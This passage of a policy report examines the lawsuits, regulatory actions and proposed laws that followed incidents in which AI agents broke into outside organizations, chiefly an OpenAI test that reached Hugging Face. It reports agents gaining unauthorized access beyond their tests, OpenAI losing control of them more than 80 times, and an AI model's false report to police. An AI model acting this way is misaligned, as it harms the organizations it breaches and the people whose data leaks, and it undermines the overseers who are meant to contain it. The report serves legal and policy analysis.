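Courts wouldn't have to catch every case to make companies careful. If protection costs $19 million and neither company has it, each would buy it if it faced more than a 10% chance of having to compensate the other in full. If protection costs $25 million, that chance would have to exceed 70%. Weak enforcement can therefore get companies to take cheap precautions, such as revoking an exposed key, but not expensive ones.

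The victim has to show who caused the loss. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators in the Pan Am case needed months of forensic work to trace the bag. Lowenstein Sandler describes an additional problem with breaches by AI agents: the company that caused the harm holds most of the evidence and may not look at it until something else prompts a search. At least some of the organizations attacked by Anthropic's models learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and they couldn't have sued before then.

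### The lawsuits against Mercor

On April 1, 2026, about a week after the LiteLLM attack, Lisa Gill filed the first class action against Mercor that The Next Web reported. She alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft, and that the company relied on an open-source package without monitoring it adequately. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an automated summary of news reports, reports at least seven class actions. Some of the claims don't depend on the breach, because they concern how Mercor collected and shared workers' data, including screenshots of their computers.

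These suits are meant to protect the people whose identity documents and Social Security numbers may have leaked, not the AI developers whose training methods may have leaked too. They could make data contractors more careful with personal records but do little to protect their customers' secrets. A developer may also prefer not to sue, because it would have to discuss in court what it had lost.

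### The lawsuits over AI agents' attacks

Regulators acted first. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

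| Filed in 2026 | Who is suing | Defendants | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | OpenAI | A court order against unauthorized access |
| November 12 | Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | A court order |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI | Changed practices, civil penalties and surrendered profits |

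LASST, a nonprofit law group, has sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. LASST is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

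The suit relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to prove its case, though. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew what was happening or were willfully blind to it (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

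Some evidence supports the second possibility. OpenAI's staff knew in June that test agents were using the package service to reach other systems, but the test continued. However, OpenAI says the warning was ignored because of poor communication, which is different from deliberately avoiding the truth.

The four advocacy groups sued five developers at once. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including an AI model's false report to the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, the court order would bind several rivals at the same time. In the model, that stops each company from waiting for the others to pay first.

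California has more power than a private group. Its suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, and asks a judge to make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

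According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure doesn't show how many outside organizations the agents harmed. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of the incidents, while OpenAI describes its response as extensive and transparent.

OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). California has a reasonable basis for treating OpenAI's conduct as more serious than Anthropic's or Meta's. Those companies' models also broke into outside organizations, but they used an internet connection that their developers say was open by mistake. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its tests after finding that somebody had taken over its package service.

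A penalty can work like the fine in Kunreuther and Heal's model. In the two-company example, a fine of just over $1 million would be enough to make both companies protect themselves. For a company with nine unprotected partners, the fine would have to exceed $11 million. But the model's fine applies to every unprotected company, even if nothing has gone wrong. A lawsuit after a famous attack gives a company less reason to be careful if it expects its own failures to go unnoticed.

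Hugging Face could seek compensation itself, since California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue. But it may see little advantage in a long lawsuit against OpenAI, which is also its customer.

### Is it a crime if an AI agent breaks in?

Prosecutors would have great difficulty convicting a developer under current US law. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Some charges over the resulting damage require only recklessness, but the access itself must still be intentional.

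In the Hugging Face attack, no employee is known to have told the agents to enter the company's systems. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Meta's case is different because people did order the model to hack a company. But they thought the company was fictional, so they apparently didn't know the fact that made the access unauthorized.

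Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A criminal case would depend heavily on intent. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have known that it was a real company and that he had no permission, and prosecutors could charge him personally. They can't charge an agent, and its reasoning doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

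Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, makes the best case for prosecution. He argues that after several such attacks, a developer can no longer claim not to know what its agents might do. This would make a second attack look much worse to a jury than the first. But the Justice Department's standard seems to require the developer to know that its agents are breaking into another company at the time, not just that agents sometimes do this. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if staff watched an attack on an outside company and let it continue.

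*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over OpenAI's agents as of October 13. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is still useful against people who deliberately steal credentials, but it gives developers little reason to contain their agents better.

### Proposed changes to the law

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

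According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the CFAA to make a developer liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. The "should have known" standard would matter most in cases like the Hugging Face attack, because prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone at the developer intended a break-in. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable, including whether it should have left the package service connected to the internet.

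The bill may not pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Bailey also doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to every technology.

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This is closer to the liability in Kunreuther and Heal's model because the developer would pay the company it harmed. Victims would still need to learn of the breach and get the developer's records, so the proposal would work better alongside a duty to notify victims.
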